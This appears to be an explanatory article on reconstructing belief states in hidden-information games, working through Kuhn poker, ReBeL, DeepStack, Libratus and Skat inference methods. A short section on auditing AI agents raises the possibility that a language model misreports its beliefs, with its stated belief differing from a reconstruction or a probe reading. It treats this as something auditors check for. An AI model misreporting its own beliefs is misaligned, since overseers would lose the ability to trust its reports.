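# Belief-state reconstruction for AI agents in hidden-information games

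## What a belief state is and how actions reveal it

In a hidden-information game, some players know facts that others do not. These facts are cards in poker, the ranks of opposing pieces in the board game Stratego, and secret roles in party games such as Werewolf. Game theorists also call these imperfect-information games, in contrast to chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. To play one well, a player must estimate what the others hold, and often what they know and believe too.

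Most of the evidence for that estimate comes from what the others do. People bet, pass or accuse a neighbour partly because of what they can see, so an observer who knows roughly how someone plays can infer hidden facts from their moves. This is called belief-state reconstruction. Programs that play poker or bridge do it to choose their own moves. Researchers who study AI agents do it from outside, to find out whether an agent blundered, lied, colluded or used information it should not have had.

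A three-card form of poker is small enough to show the whole procedure by hand. Kuhn devised it in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* because ordinary poker was too complex to analyse completely. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king (J, Q and K, with K highest). Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player either checks too or bets, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, there is a showdown, in which both players reveal their cards and the higher card wins the pot. After a fold, the cards stay hidden.

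An information set is all the situations a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds Q and has just seen the other player bet could be facing K or J, and these two situations make up one information set. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The size of the set depends on what the observer can see. In an example from Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, two players each roll two dice and keep one of them covered. Each player sees three of the four dice and has 6 possibilities left, while a spectator who sees only the two open dice has 36.

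A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It has to give the same probabilities throughout an information set, since the player can't tell which situation in the set is the real one. A player model is the policy that an observer assumes or learns for someone else in order to interpret their actions, and it may not match the real policy. As Brown and colleagues point out, a human opponent does not announce a policy, so the true probabilities stay unknown. A belief state is a probability for each situation that the player or observer still considers possible.

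### Bayes' rule for an action

When someone acts, each hidden state gets a new weight:

new probability of a state ∝ old probability of that state × probability of the action in that state

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each state's new probability is its product divided by the sum of the products for all states. The old probabilities come from the deal and earlier play, and the probability of the action comes from the player model.

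Suppose the first player always bets with K, never with Q, and one time in three with J. The bet with J is a bluff, since J can win only if the other player folds. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria (sets of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Within that family, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the rate of bluffing with J is tied to the rate of betting with K, and a player who always bets with K bluffs with J one time in three.

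Now the first player bets, and the second player holds Q. Before the bet, K and J each had probability 1/2. The product for K is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and for J it is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 2/3, gives K a probability of 3/4 and J a probability of 1/4.

A second player who holds K knows that the first player holds J, because the first player's card must be Q or J and a player with Q never bets. By the same reasoning, a second player who holds J knows that the first player holds K. The same public bet therefore produces three different belief states, depending on the observer's card.

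Checks are also evidence. Under the same policy, a player with K never checks, so after a check an opponent holding Q is certain the player has J, and an opponent holding J is certain the player has Q. An opponent holding K learns less, because the player could have either Q or J. A player always checks with Q and checks two times in three with J. Multiplying these rates by the prior of 1/2 for each card gives 1/2 and 1/3, which normalize to probabilities of 3/5 for Q and 2/5 for J.

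In a longer game, the update repeats with every move. A situation's reach probability is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and actions that lead to it, and a player's belief state is the reach probabilities across the information set, rescaled to add up to one. For the Q-holder, the deal K–Q has probability 1/6 and the bet then has probability 1, while J–Q has probability 1/6 and the bet then has probability 1/3. The reach probabilities are therefore 1/6 and 1/18, a ratio of three to one, as before. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, splits the product into one factor for chance and one for each player, and observes that a player's own factor is the same everywhere in that player's information set, so it cancels in the rescaling. Computing what the Q-holder should believe therefore requires a model of the bettor but not of the Q-holder.

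### When the player model is wrong

The accuracy of the result above depends on the one-in-three estimate of how often the first player bluffs with J. If the Q-holder thinks instead that the first player never bluffs, the product for J becomes zero and K gets probability 1. If the Q-holder thinks the first player bets every J, the two products are equal, and K and J each get probability 1/2.

The right play depends on the belief. After the bet, the pot holds three chips and calling costs one, so a call gains three chips against J and loses one against K, compared with folding.

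| Assumed betting rate with J | Probability of K | Probability of J | Average gain from calling instead of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | −1 chip |
| One time in three | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1 chip |

The loss from a wrong model depends on how the first player really plays. If the first player bluffs a third of the time, a wrong model loses nothing on this hand, because calling and folding have the same expected value. If the first player bets every J, a Q-holder who believes the first player never bluffs loses an average of one chip with each fold, compared with calling.

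"Never bluffs" has a worse problem when the second player holds K and faces a bet. The bettor must have Q or J, but the model gives both a zero chance of betting. The products therefore add up to zero, and Bayes' rule cannot be applied. The usual solution is to give every action a nonzero starting probability. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, does this in Kuhn poker with a starting distribution equivalent to having already seen each action once at each information set.

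An observer can also be uncertain about the player's policy. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) separates this uncertainty from uncertainty about the game and updates both from play. If each of the three models in the table has a weight of 1/3, the average betting rate with J is 4/9, and after a bet the Q-holder should assign K a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. This is lower than the 75% average of the table's three answers because a bet is more likely to come from someone who bets every J, so the weight on that model rises from 1/3 to 6/13. The average policy is enough for choosing a move, provided the averaging is done over complete strategies. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) proves that any response has the same expected payoff against the average policy as against the full distribution of possible policies.

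In a game with open information, the observer could estimate the one-in-three figure by counting the opponent's actions in each situation. When cards are hidden, the observer may not know which situation to count an action under. Ganzfried and Sun isolate this difficulty in a small game where the observer always holds Q, the opponent holds K or J with equal chance, and the observer sees the size of each bet but never the opponent's card. If the observer in our example also never saw the card, and saw bets in two hands out of three, the opponent might be betting every K and a third of the Js, or betting two thirds of the time with either card. A bet means K with probability 3/4 under the first policy and 1/2 under the second, but seeing more such hands would not help the observer distinguish the policies, because both produce the same betting rate.

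Showdowns partly solve this problem in standard Kuhn poker, since a player who calls with the king sees the jack. But a fold leaves the cards hidden, and Ganzfried warns that always playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee that the observer collects the information needed to correct it.

More data can make the observer confidently wrong. A common shortcut is to choose a few candidate policies in advance and shift weight among them as evidence comes in. Ganzfried shows how this can fail in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. The candidates play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their plain average is exactly the opponent's policy, but the weights do not stay equal. On average, every three rounds multiply each candidate's weight by the product of its three probabilities,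 which is 0.032 for the first, 0.018 for the second and 0.030 for the third. Because the first product is the largest, the first candidate ends up with all the weight in the long run, and the observer becomes certain that the opponent plays rock a fifth of the time instead of a third.

This matters surprisingly little for winning chips. Ganzfried tested the shortcut with ten candidates in Kuhn poker, playing 3,000 hands in the first seat against each of 100 randomly drawn opponents. By the end it earned an average of 0.557 a hand, where the ante is 1. Knowing each opponent's exact policy would have earned 0.576, and the best equilibrium policy would have earned 0.173. A new method that searches the whole space of policies earned 0.573. The opponents came from the same distribution that the methods assumed, which makes this test easier than real play. Ganzfried and Sun give a general reason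 for the small losses. If every probability in the model is close to the truth, the payoff from a given response is close as well.

Small changes in an opponent's assumed strategy can change beliefs a lot. Suppose a player holding K sees a bet and thinks the opponent bets with J one time in a hundred and never with Q. The player is then certain that the opponent holds J. If the assumed rate for Q rose from zero to one in a hundred, the two cards would become equally likely, even though betting Q that rarely would hardly affect anyone's winnings. The effect is largest for actions that the model treats as rare, and these are often the moves an outside examiner wants to explain.

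### Beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is a belief about what another player believes. The bettor in the example needs one after bluffing with J. The bettor knows that the other player is equally likely to hold Q or K. A player with Q would give J a probability of 1/4, while a player with K would be certain of J. The bettor's second-order belief assigns probability 1/2 to each of these cases. Averaging them to 5/8 would lose the distinction between the two cases, which matters because the bluff can succeed only against Q.

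The 1/4 holds only if the opponent expects a bluff one time in three. The bettor's own policy cancels out of the bettor's belief about the cards, but the opponent's belief depends on the opponent's model of that policy. The bettor can manipulate this model. Ganzfried and Sun describe a player who starts out very cautiously, waits for the opponent to adjust, and then turns aggressive. Such a player uses the early hands to convince the opponent that they never bluff, so that the opponent will later fold a Q. The same change of style can also be unplanned, when a player notices that a run of poor cards has made them look cautious.

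Schmid describes how to take this reasoning further: list the states the opponent could be in, then for each of those list the states the opponent must consider possible for you, and repeat until nothing new appears. A bettor with J has to consider opponents holding Q or K. An opponent with Q considers J and K possible, and one with K considers J and Q possible. After two steps, all three cards are on the bettor's list, including the two the bettor does not hold. With three cards the list stops there, but in a game like Stratego it grows far too long for a computer to write out.

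### The player and the auditor

Everything so far has served a player, who sees only one hand and has to act without knowing the hidden facts. An auditor is anyone who examines the play from outside, during the game or after it. The auditor may know every card and have a complete log, but wants to know what each player had reason to believe at the time.

Full information can mislead an auditor who is judging a decision. Suppose the Q-holder calls and loses a chip when the bettor turns over K. Given what the Q-holder knew, the bettor held K with probability 3/4 and calling was exactly as good as folding, though the call looks like an error to someone who sees both cards. Some judgements do not depend on a player model. A K-holder who folds has made a mistake whatever the bettor's habits are, since no card beats K. For the Q-holder, the judgement depends entirely on the assumed bluffing rate.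 An auditor may be able to read the one-in-three bluffing rule in the bettor's program, but the Q-holder could not. If twenty earlier hands had shown no bluff, it was reasonable for the Q-holder to estimate a lower rate and fold. The auditor therefore has to set aside the bettor's true policy as well as the true cards. In some games, such as the hidden-role game Avalon, the auditor also has to allow for players not knowing what the others are trying to achieve.

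When the player is an AI agent, its "belief" can mean three different things. A reconstructed belief is a belief state that an outside observer computes from the evidence available to the player. An elicited belief is what the agent says when asked what it believes. A decoded belief is an estimate that a trained probe, usually a small classifier, makes from the model's internal activity.

Reconstruction, the model's own answer and a probe can disagree. For a language model that holds Q and faces the bet, the reconstruction might give J a probability of 1/4, while the model answers "one in ten" when asked and a probe on its activity gives 1/2. The model may be reasoning badly or misreporting what it thinks. But the auditor may equally have assumed the wrong bluffing rate, or the probe may have picked up a pattern that merely tends to accompany a jack.

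## Poker: beliefs that depend on the assumed strategy

Full-sized poker doesn't come with a known betting policy, as the three-card example did, so a program has to work out a good policy and the beliefs that go with it at the same time. The standard test is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players get two private cards each, five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting, and a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that the game has about 10^161 decision points. That is far too many to solve at once, so programs solve the part of the game they are in, which requires some account of the hands each player could have reached that point with.

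### The referee game

Brown and colleagues at Facebook AI Research explain their program ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning) with a thought experiment. Two players each get one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards, 156 numbers in all. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card.

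Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to compute the same probabilities for each player's card. If a player announces "raise with an ace, fold everything else" and the referee raises, everyone, including the player who holds the card, learns that it is an ace. The 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card, are always common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

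A public belief state consists of these probabilities together with the public events so far. Formally, it is a probability distribution over S₁ and another over S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the sets of private situations that players 1 and 2 could be in, given what everyone has seen. The referee game has no hidden information in the usual sense, since both players can see the whole "position". Brown and colleagues point out that it is strategically identical to the original game, provided that the players' policies are common knowledge in the original game too. The usual defence is that an opponent who plays long enough would eventually work out the policy.

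Texas hold'em has 1,326 two-card hands, so the belief about each player's hand is a list of 1,326 probabilities. After each action, Bayes' rule updates the whole list for the player who acted, as in Kuhn poker. Suppose the policy is to raise with every pair and with a fifth of all other hands. Pairs make up 78 of the 1,326 hands, or 5.9%. After a raise, the probability of a pair is 78 ÷ (78 + 0.2 × 1,248), or 23.8%. When the first three shared cards appear, the probabilities of the 150 hands that contain at least one of them drop to zero, and the rest scale up.

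Each player also knows their own two cards, so they can remove the 101 hands that include either card from the opponent's list and rescale the remaining probabilities to get their own belief state. The public lists omit this step so that they are the same for everybody.

### Why a position has no fixed value

A chess program can look a few moves ahead and assign a value to each position it reaches. This method fails in games with hidden information, and a version of rock-paper-scissors shows why. The winner gets one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. Player 1 moves first, but player 2 doesn't see the move. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

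Against that mix, all three of player 1's moves have an average value of zero. A program that looked one move ahead and used these values would have no reason to prefer 40–40–20 to playing rock every time. *ReBeL* (2020), Meta AI's plain-language account of its program of that name, attributes the mistake to the assumption that player 2's policy stays fixed. If player 1 always chose rock, player 2 would switch to paper, and the value of rock would fall from 0 to −1. The value of "player 1 chose rock" therefore depends on how often player 1 chooses rock. Similarly, a bluff in poker is worth less the more often a player tries it.

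Brown and colleagues note that in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a position that includes the probabilities (a public belief state) has a unique value under equilibrium play. But inferring those probabilities is circular. To calculate what a bet reveals, a program needs to know the bettor's policy with every hand. To work out a good policy for the bettor, it needs to know how the opponent will respond, which depends on what the bet reveals.

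### ReBeL's loop

ReBeL handles the circular dependence between beliefs and strategy by updating both repeatedly. It uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which starts from an arbitrary policy for both players and improves it in small steps. For each action, CFR keeps a running total of "regret", meaning how much better that action would have done than the policy as a whole. Actions with more regret get a higher probability in the next round.

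1. ReBeL starts from a public belief state and builds a limited subgame. In poker this extends to the end of the current betting round.
2. It takes the current policies for both players and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the public belief state at each point where the subgame stops.
3. A value network, trained on earlier play, estimates what each possible hand is worth at each of those points. CFR uses these values to adjust the policies. The new policies imply new beliefs, so ReBeL goes back to step 2.
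4. After many iterations, ReBeL averages the results. The average value of each hand at the start of the subgame becomes a training example for the value network. The average policies can train a policy network, which gives later searches a better starting point.
5. ReBeL picks one of the iterations at random, follows its policies to a stopping point, and starts again from the public belief state there. One player makes random moves a quarter of the time so that training also covers unusual situations.

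CFR's policy on a single iteration can be poor, but the average policy over iterations approaches an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an idealised value network, the error in the values shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations.

The choice of training situations mattered a lot. In a cut-down form of hold'em, a network trained on the situations ReBeL reached in self-play did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the entire game, while one trained on randomly generated beliefs learned nothing useful. In full hold'em, each input to the value network has 2,660 numbers, of which 2,652 are the probabilities of the two players' possible hands. The input grows with the number of private situations, which is why the method fails in games like Fog of War chess.

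### When the opponent has a different policy

ReBeL controls both sides during training, so it has access to both policies, but against a real opponent only to its own. The obvious approach, which researchers call "unsafe" search, is to solve the game, assume that the opponent follows the solution, calculate beliefs from it and play the best reply.

Even almost perfect beliefs can lead to a strategy that is easy to exploit. In the rock-paper-scissors game, Brown and colleagues imagine a solver that puts player 1's policy at 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Paper now earns player 2 an average of one ten-thousandth of a point, so the solver may have player 2 choose paper every time. An opponent who knows how the solver works can then choose scissors and win two points a round.

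Brown and Sandholm use a coin game to show the same problem with a less delicate belief. One player, the holder, sees how a coin landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns the holder $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the holder plays on, the other player guesses the side. The holder loses $1 if the guess is correct and earns $1 if it is wrong.

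The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time. By playing on, the holder then earns an average of $0.50 with heads and loses an average of $0.50 with tails, the same as by selling, and so averages zero overall. If the selling prices were swapped, the guesser should say heads three quarters of the time. The guesser's best strategy depends on what the holder would have received by selling, so the guesser can't find it by looking only at what happens after the holder plays on.

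Suppose a program begins with a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, in which the holder plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. By Bayes' rule, the chance of heads after the holder plays on is 3/5. Given that belief, the guesser does best by always guessing heads. But a holder who expects this will always sell heads and always play on with tails, winning $0.75 on average. The blueprint's guesser, who sometimes forfeits at a cost of $1, would have lost only $0.50 on average.

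In the safe alternative, the program gives the holder an imaginary choice before solving the subgame. The holder can enter the subgame or take a fixed payment equal to what they could already have earned there against the blueprint. In this example, the payment is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Always guessing heads no longer scores well in the calculation, because a holder with tails would enter and earn $1. The solver has to find a policy that works against holders with either heads or tails, regardless of how often each actually occurs.

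| Guesser's policy after the holder plays on | Chance of guessing heads | Most the holder can average |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the blueprint belief | 100% | $0.75 |
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | $0.50 |
| One safe method, Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Optimal | 25% | $0 |

Maxmargin lowers the holder's earnings as far below the fixed payments as possible. To get closer to the optimum, a method must also account for what the holder gave up by not selling. Brown and Sandholm introduce a technique that does this.

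The poker experiments show why people kept using unsafe search anyway. They measured exploitability, which is how much more a policy loses to the worst possible opponent than an equilibrium policy would, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In one small form of hold'em, unsafe search lowered the blueprint's exploitability from 89 to 15, while a basic safe method lowered it only to 60. But in a larger form with a more detailed blueprint, unsafe search raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the best of the methods with a fixed payment lowered it to 9.

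Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, follows a detailed blueprint strategy early in the hand. From the third betting round at the latest, it solves the rest of the hand again, with a fixed payoff for the opponent for each hand they might hold. It can't start much earlier because its subgames always run to the end of the game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives this as the reason Libratus uses a lookup table in the first half. Libratus also adds any bet size that the blueprint left out. Unsafe search has no starting belief after such a bet, because the blueprint never assigned the bet a probability.

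DeepStack goes further and solves again at every decision. As Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack*, it carries two lists through the hand: the probabilities of its own possible cards, and a limit on what the opponent could earn with each of theirs. DeepStack updates both from its latest solution when it acts, and changes neither when the opponent acts. Although the opponent's bet is evidence about their cards, DeepStack doesn't need to update the lists on it because the solver works out a plausible set of opposing hands. It does this by dealing the opponent a random hand and letting them enter the subgame or take the payment, which selects the hands that a good player would want to enter with. Schmid adds that DeepStack can calculate the first list exactly, since it depends only on DeepStack's own policy.

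In practice, DeepStack uses an estimate of the opponent's hands to speed up its first decision in each betting round. When it acts second, it mixes in enough random hands to keep its theoretical guarantee. When it acts first, it uses a faster method that loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

ReBeL has a simpler solution, which is to pick a random iteration of CFR during play and assume that both players follow that iteration's policies. The resulting policy may be lopsided, such as always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors, but the opponent can't predict which policy it will be. Brown and colleagues prove that this comes close to an equilibrium on average if the value network is accurate.

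These guarantees all limit losses. With exact payments, safe solving leaves a policy no more exploitable than the blueprint. Libratus estimates the payments. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, its exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest it could reach by changing its strategy in those subgames. DeepStack's limit is k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the error of its value network, T is the number of iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. This limit does not strictly apply to the program that played people. To act at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which Moravčík and colleagues say voids the theorem.

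The proofs cover only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They don't guarantee the largest possible win against a weak player, or that the program has a correct belief about what a particular opponent is holding. DeepStack can play well without such a belief.

### The matches against professionals

Several years ago, these programs showed that computers could beat professionals at two-player poker. The margins below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals regard 50 as a sizable win rate, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

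| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | ±40 (95% interval) |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 top specialists | 120,000 | 147 | ±39 (one standard error) |
| ReBeL (2020) | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 | ±69 (one standard error) |

The errors are on different scales. A 95% interval for ReBeL would be about ±135, so its win was statistically significant, but the size of the win is very uncertain. DeepStack's figure comes from AIVAT, a method that removes much of the effect of luck from the results. The raw figure was 492 ± 220.

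The margins are also a poor guide to which program was strongest, because the opponents differed so much. Only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and the best of those 11 lost by 70 ± 119, which could be chance. Of the four professionals who faced Libratus, Kim did best, losing by 29 with a standard error of 78.

### Public belief states since poker

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts the approach to competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players move at once and keep parts of their teams hidden. The program began as a version of ReBeL and still runs CFR over public belief states with a value network. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes the opponent knows the hidden details of its team. It therefore needs beliefs only about the opponent's team, but it can't plan to exploit the opponent's uncertainty.

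Strong play doesn't always require an equilibrium guarantee. The card game *Legends of Code and Magic* has around 2^101 belief states, far too many for the methods above. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) presents an agent for this game whose search has no such guarantee. It beat the reigning champion program, which doesn't search, in 51.35% of 10,000 games (95% interval 50.37 to 52.33). Without search, the same agent won only 26.8%. Rubin warns that such a search could be exploitable, but when he attacked both programs with the same procedure, his agent resisted better than the champion.

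### What an equilibrium belief tells an auditor

Suppose an auditor enters a disputed hand into a solver, which calculates a 25% chance that the bettor was bluffing. That figure assumes the bettor was following the equilibrium strategy the solver computed. It is a reasonable belief about a strong opponent whose habits are unknown, so it is a fair standard for judging a player who had to act without knowing them. But the actual bettor may never bluff, or may bluff constantly. To estimate what the bettor held, the auditor needs a player model based on how that bettor plays.

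Even when both players play perfectly, the correct belief about an opponent's hand can depend on which equilibrium the solver found. In one equilibrium of three-card poker, the first player always bets with a king, while in another the first player never bets. After a check, a second player holding the queen should give the king a probability of zero in the first case and one half in the second. Both strategies are optimal, so an auditor can't tell from the quality of play which belief was right.

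An auditor also can't simply read a program's beliefs about its opponent from its own records. DeepStack keeps no running estimate of its opponent's cards. ReBeL does, but during a match it takes its beliefs from a randomly chosen iteration to make itself harder to exploit, so an auditor would be wrong to treat them as its best guess about the opponent.

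## Skat: weighing possible deals with a learned model of the players

A program can learn from records of online games how people tend to act with different cards. Researchers at the University of Alberta did this for Skat, a three-player card game popular in Germany. Each player gets ten of the 32 cards, and the last two lie face down as the "skat". The players bid, and the winner becomes the soloist, who plays against the other two, the defenders. The soloist usually picks up the skat, discards two cards face down and announces the type of game. In a suit game, the trumps are the four jacks and one suit, while in a grand they are only the jacks. In either, the soloist normally needs at least 61 of the 120 card points to win. A null game has no trumps, and the soloist must lose every trick.

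Ten tricks follow. In each, everyone plays a card, matching the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins unless someone plays a trump.

A defender about to lead to the first trick sees only ten cards. The other 22 can be divided among the other two hands and the discards in about 42 million ways. The soloist's bids depended on the ten cards they held before picking up the skat, and any two of their twelve cards could have come from the skat. Each arrangement therefore has 66 possible histories, which makes 2.8 billion states in all.

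The poker programs kept a probability for each of the 1,326 hands a player could hold. *Improving AI in Skat through Human Imitation and Policy Based Inference* (Rebstock, 2019) explains why this doesn't work in Skat, where a soloist who picks up the skat can see any of 225,792,840 combinations of twelve cards.

### Solving one deal at a time

Skat programs have mostly relied on Perfect Information Monte Carlo search. The program generates a deal that fits what it has seen, works out the best card as if all hands were face up, and repeats this for many deals. It then plays the card that did best overall.

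The obvious flaw is that every player in these imagined games can see all the cards. Buro, Long and colleagues point out in *Improving State Evaluation, Inference, and Search in Trick-Based Card Games* that this makes null games look almost hopeless for the soloist. The imagined defenders go straight for the weak suit, which real defenders often fail to find.

The results also depend on which deals the program samples. The rules exclude some deals, since a player who doesn't follow suit has no cards left in that suit. The rest aren't equally likely, and the Alberta group developed three ways of weighing them.

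Kermit, the program that Buro and colleagues presented in 2009, weighs possible deals using the bids and the announced game. Checking whether Kermit would have made the same moves with the cards in each deal would have been too slow. It could also have ruled out the true deal after a single opponent move that Kermit would not have made, because Kermit always makes the same move in the same situation and every action would therefore have had a probability of 0 or 1.

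Kermit has tables of how often features of a hand, such as the length of a suit or the number of high cards, occur with each bid. It multiplies these frequencies to weight each hand an opponent might hold. As a defender, it weights the soloist's possible hands by how well they fit the announced game. It infers nothing from the cards people play, except when someone runs out of a suit.

Even this limited evidence improved Kermit's play a lot. Over 1,600 games, Kermit averaged 996 points per 36 games, against 779 for a version that treated all possible deals as equally likely, with a standard deviation of about 50 on each average. Most of the gain came in defence. A version that used inference only as soloist finished 185 points behind the full program, while one that used it only as defender finished 41 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance.

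### Predicting each card separately

Solinas, Rebstock and Buro (2019), in *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games*, added the evidence from card play. They trained neural networks on 20 million human games to predict where each of the 32 cards was at the start of play: in one of the three hands or in the skat. The output is a table of 32 rows and four columns, and each row adds up to one. To weigh a deal, the program multiplies the 32 probabilities that match it:

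weight of a deal = product, over all cards, of the probability that the card is where the deal puts it

The network has to run only once per decision, so the program can weigh all 42 million arrangements in about two seconds. With 320 sampled deals per move, it beat Kermit's tables by 4.7 points per game in suit games and 4.8 in null games. Its 2.1-point lead in grand games was not statistically significant.

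Multiplying the probabilities treats the cards as independent, which they aren't. Suppose an opponent's play shows that they hold either the jack of clubs or the jack of spades, but not both, and each is equally likely. The best separate prediction for each jack is 1/2. If the program multiplies these predictions, it gives a probability of 1/4 to both jacks, 1/4 to neither and 1/2 to exactly one, so half of the probability goes to hands that the evidence has ruled out. Better training can't fix this, because both predictions are already correct.

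A network can avoid the problem by predicting the cards one at a time, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) does this for the card game dou dizhu. Once such a network has placed one jack, it can change its prediction for the other.

### Policy Inference

Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games*, went back to the approach that had been impractical for Kermit, which was to look at how likely each action would have been with each possible hand. They replaced Kermit's fixed choices with fast networks that imitate people. The method is called Policy Inference:

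1. Train networks on human games to give the probability of each action, given what the player could see. There are separate networks for the different decisions before card play and for card play in each type of game.
2. During a game, sample deals that are consistent with the player's own cards and everything that has happened.
3. For each deal, go back through the game. At every decision by another player, give the network the cards that this player would have held, and note the probability of what they actually did.
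4. Multiply these probabilities to get the deal's weight.
5. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights in the sample.

The weight in step 4 is the reach probability without the factors that cancel out, such as the player's own actions.

For example, suppose only two deals are possible and an opponent has taken three actions. The networks assign these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 under the first deal, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 under the second.

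| | First action | Second action | Third action | Product | Probability of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 92% |
| Second deal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 8% |

The second action is equally likely under both deals, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The first action favours the first deal by three to one, and the third action favours the same deal by four to one, so together they favour it by twelve to one. An auditor can use the same breakdown to see which moves a conclusion depends on.

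The method can handle the two black jacks because it evaluates each hand as a whole. If people rarely play a certain way with both jacks or with neither, every deal containing such a hand gets a low weight when a player plays that way.

Bids need an extra step because they don't always show the highest bid a player would have made. Someone who wins the bidding at 20 might have been willing to go much higher. In such cases the program adds up the probabilities of all the maximum bids that would have led to the same observed bidding.

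### How well the method finds the true deal

Solinas and colleagues introduced a measure called the True State Sampling Ratio:

ratio = probability given to the true deal × number of possible deals

Random guessing has a ratio of 1. At the start of play, a soloist who has picked up the skat faces 184,756 possible arrangements of the other 20 cards. If a method gives the true arrangement a probability of 1 in 1,000, its ratio is about 185.

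Rebstock and colleagues calculated the ratio at each move for the soloist and one defender in human games held out from training. They used 4,000 games for suit and grand, 3,800 for null, and 13,000 for null ouvert, which is null played with the soloist's cards face up. Policy Inference sampled 20,000 or 100,000 card arrangements. The separate card predictions used 500,000, and Kermit's tables used 3,200 for the soloist and a varying number for defenders.

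Policy Inference had the highest ratio in every type of game, for both soloists and defenders. Kermit's tables did better than the separate card predictions early in the game but worse once players had revealed more cards. All the ratios fell towards 1 at the end, when few deals remained possible.

No method could reach the maximum, because that would require certainty about the true deal every time. Even someone who knew exactly how the others play would remain unsure, because players make the same move with different hands, as the bettor in three-card poker did with either a king or a jack.

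The average ratio also doesn't show whether a method's probabilities can be trusted. A method averages 100 if it gives the true deal 100 times the random probability every time, but also if it gives 200 times the random probability in half of all cases and zero in the other half. An auditor would much prefer the first method, since the second rules out the true deal half the time.

### Better beliefs and better play

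The researchers then put each method into Kermit and left the rest of the program unchanged. They took the bids and announcements from human games, so the programs only had to play the cards. Each pair of methods played 5,000 matches in each type of game, taking turns as the soloist and the two defenders. The table shows Policy Inference's lead, in tournament points per game, when it used 20,000 samples.

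| Opponent | Suit | Grand | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inference | 10.43 | 3.55 | 6.33 |
| Kermit's tables | 5.13 | 3.12 | 2.37 |
| Separate card predictions | 2.32 | 0.64 (not significant) | 1.57 |

Rebstock repeated the analysis with a stricter test, and Policy Inference's leads over separate card predictions in suit and null games remained significant. But Policy Inference took about five times as long per move.

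More accurate beliefs did not always produce better play. Raising the sample to 100,000 increased the lead over separate card predictions to 2.86 in suit games and 2.10 in grands, but reduced it to 1.03 in null games. A cheating version of Kermit, which put all its probability on the true deal, beat the separate card predictions by 9.82 points in null games but lost to them by 3.25 in suit games and 8.49 in grands.

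Rebstock and colleagues leave this unexplained. The search method is a likely cause because it assumes that the opponents can see all the cards too. If the true deal is lost against perfect defence, the search rates every card as equally bad, so the cheating program doesn't favour cards that might lead real defenders into a mistake. A program that considers several deals will prefer cards that win in some of them. An auditor therefore can't take a weak move as proof that a player misjudged the cards.

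### When players mislead the model

Rebstock and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a player easier to deceive, because the player draws conclusions from other people's moves. In the example with two deals, the first two actions put the probability of the first deal at 75%, and the third raises it to 92%. If the second deal is the real one, an opponent who knows the model can choose that third action to make the observer more confident in the wrong deal.

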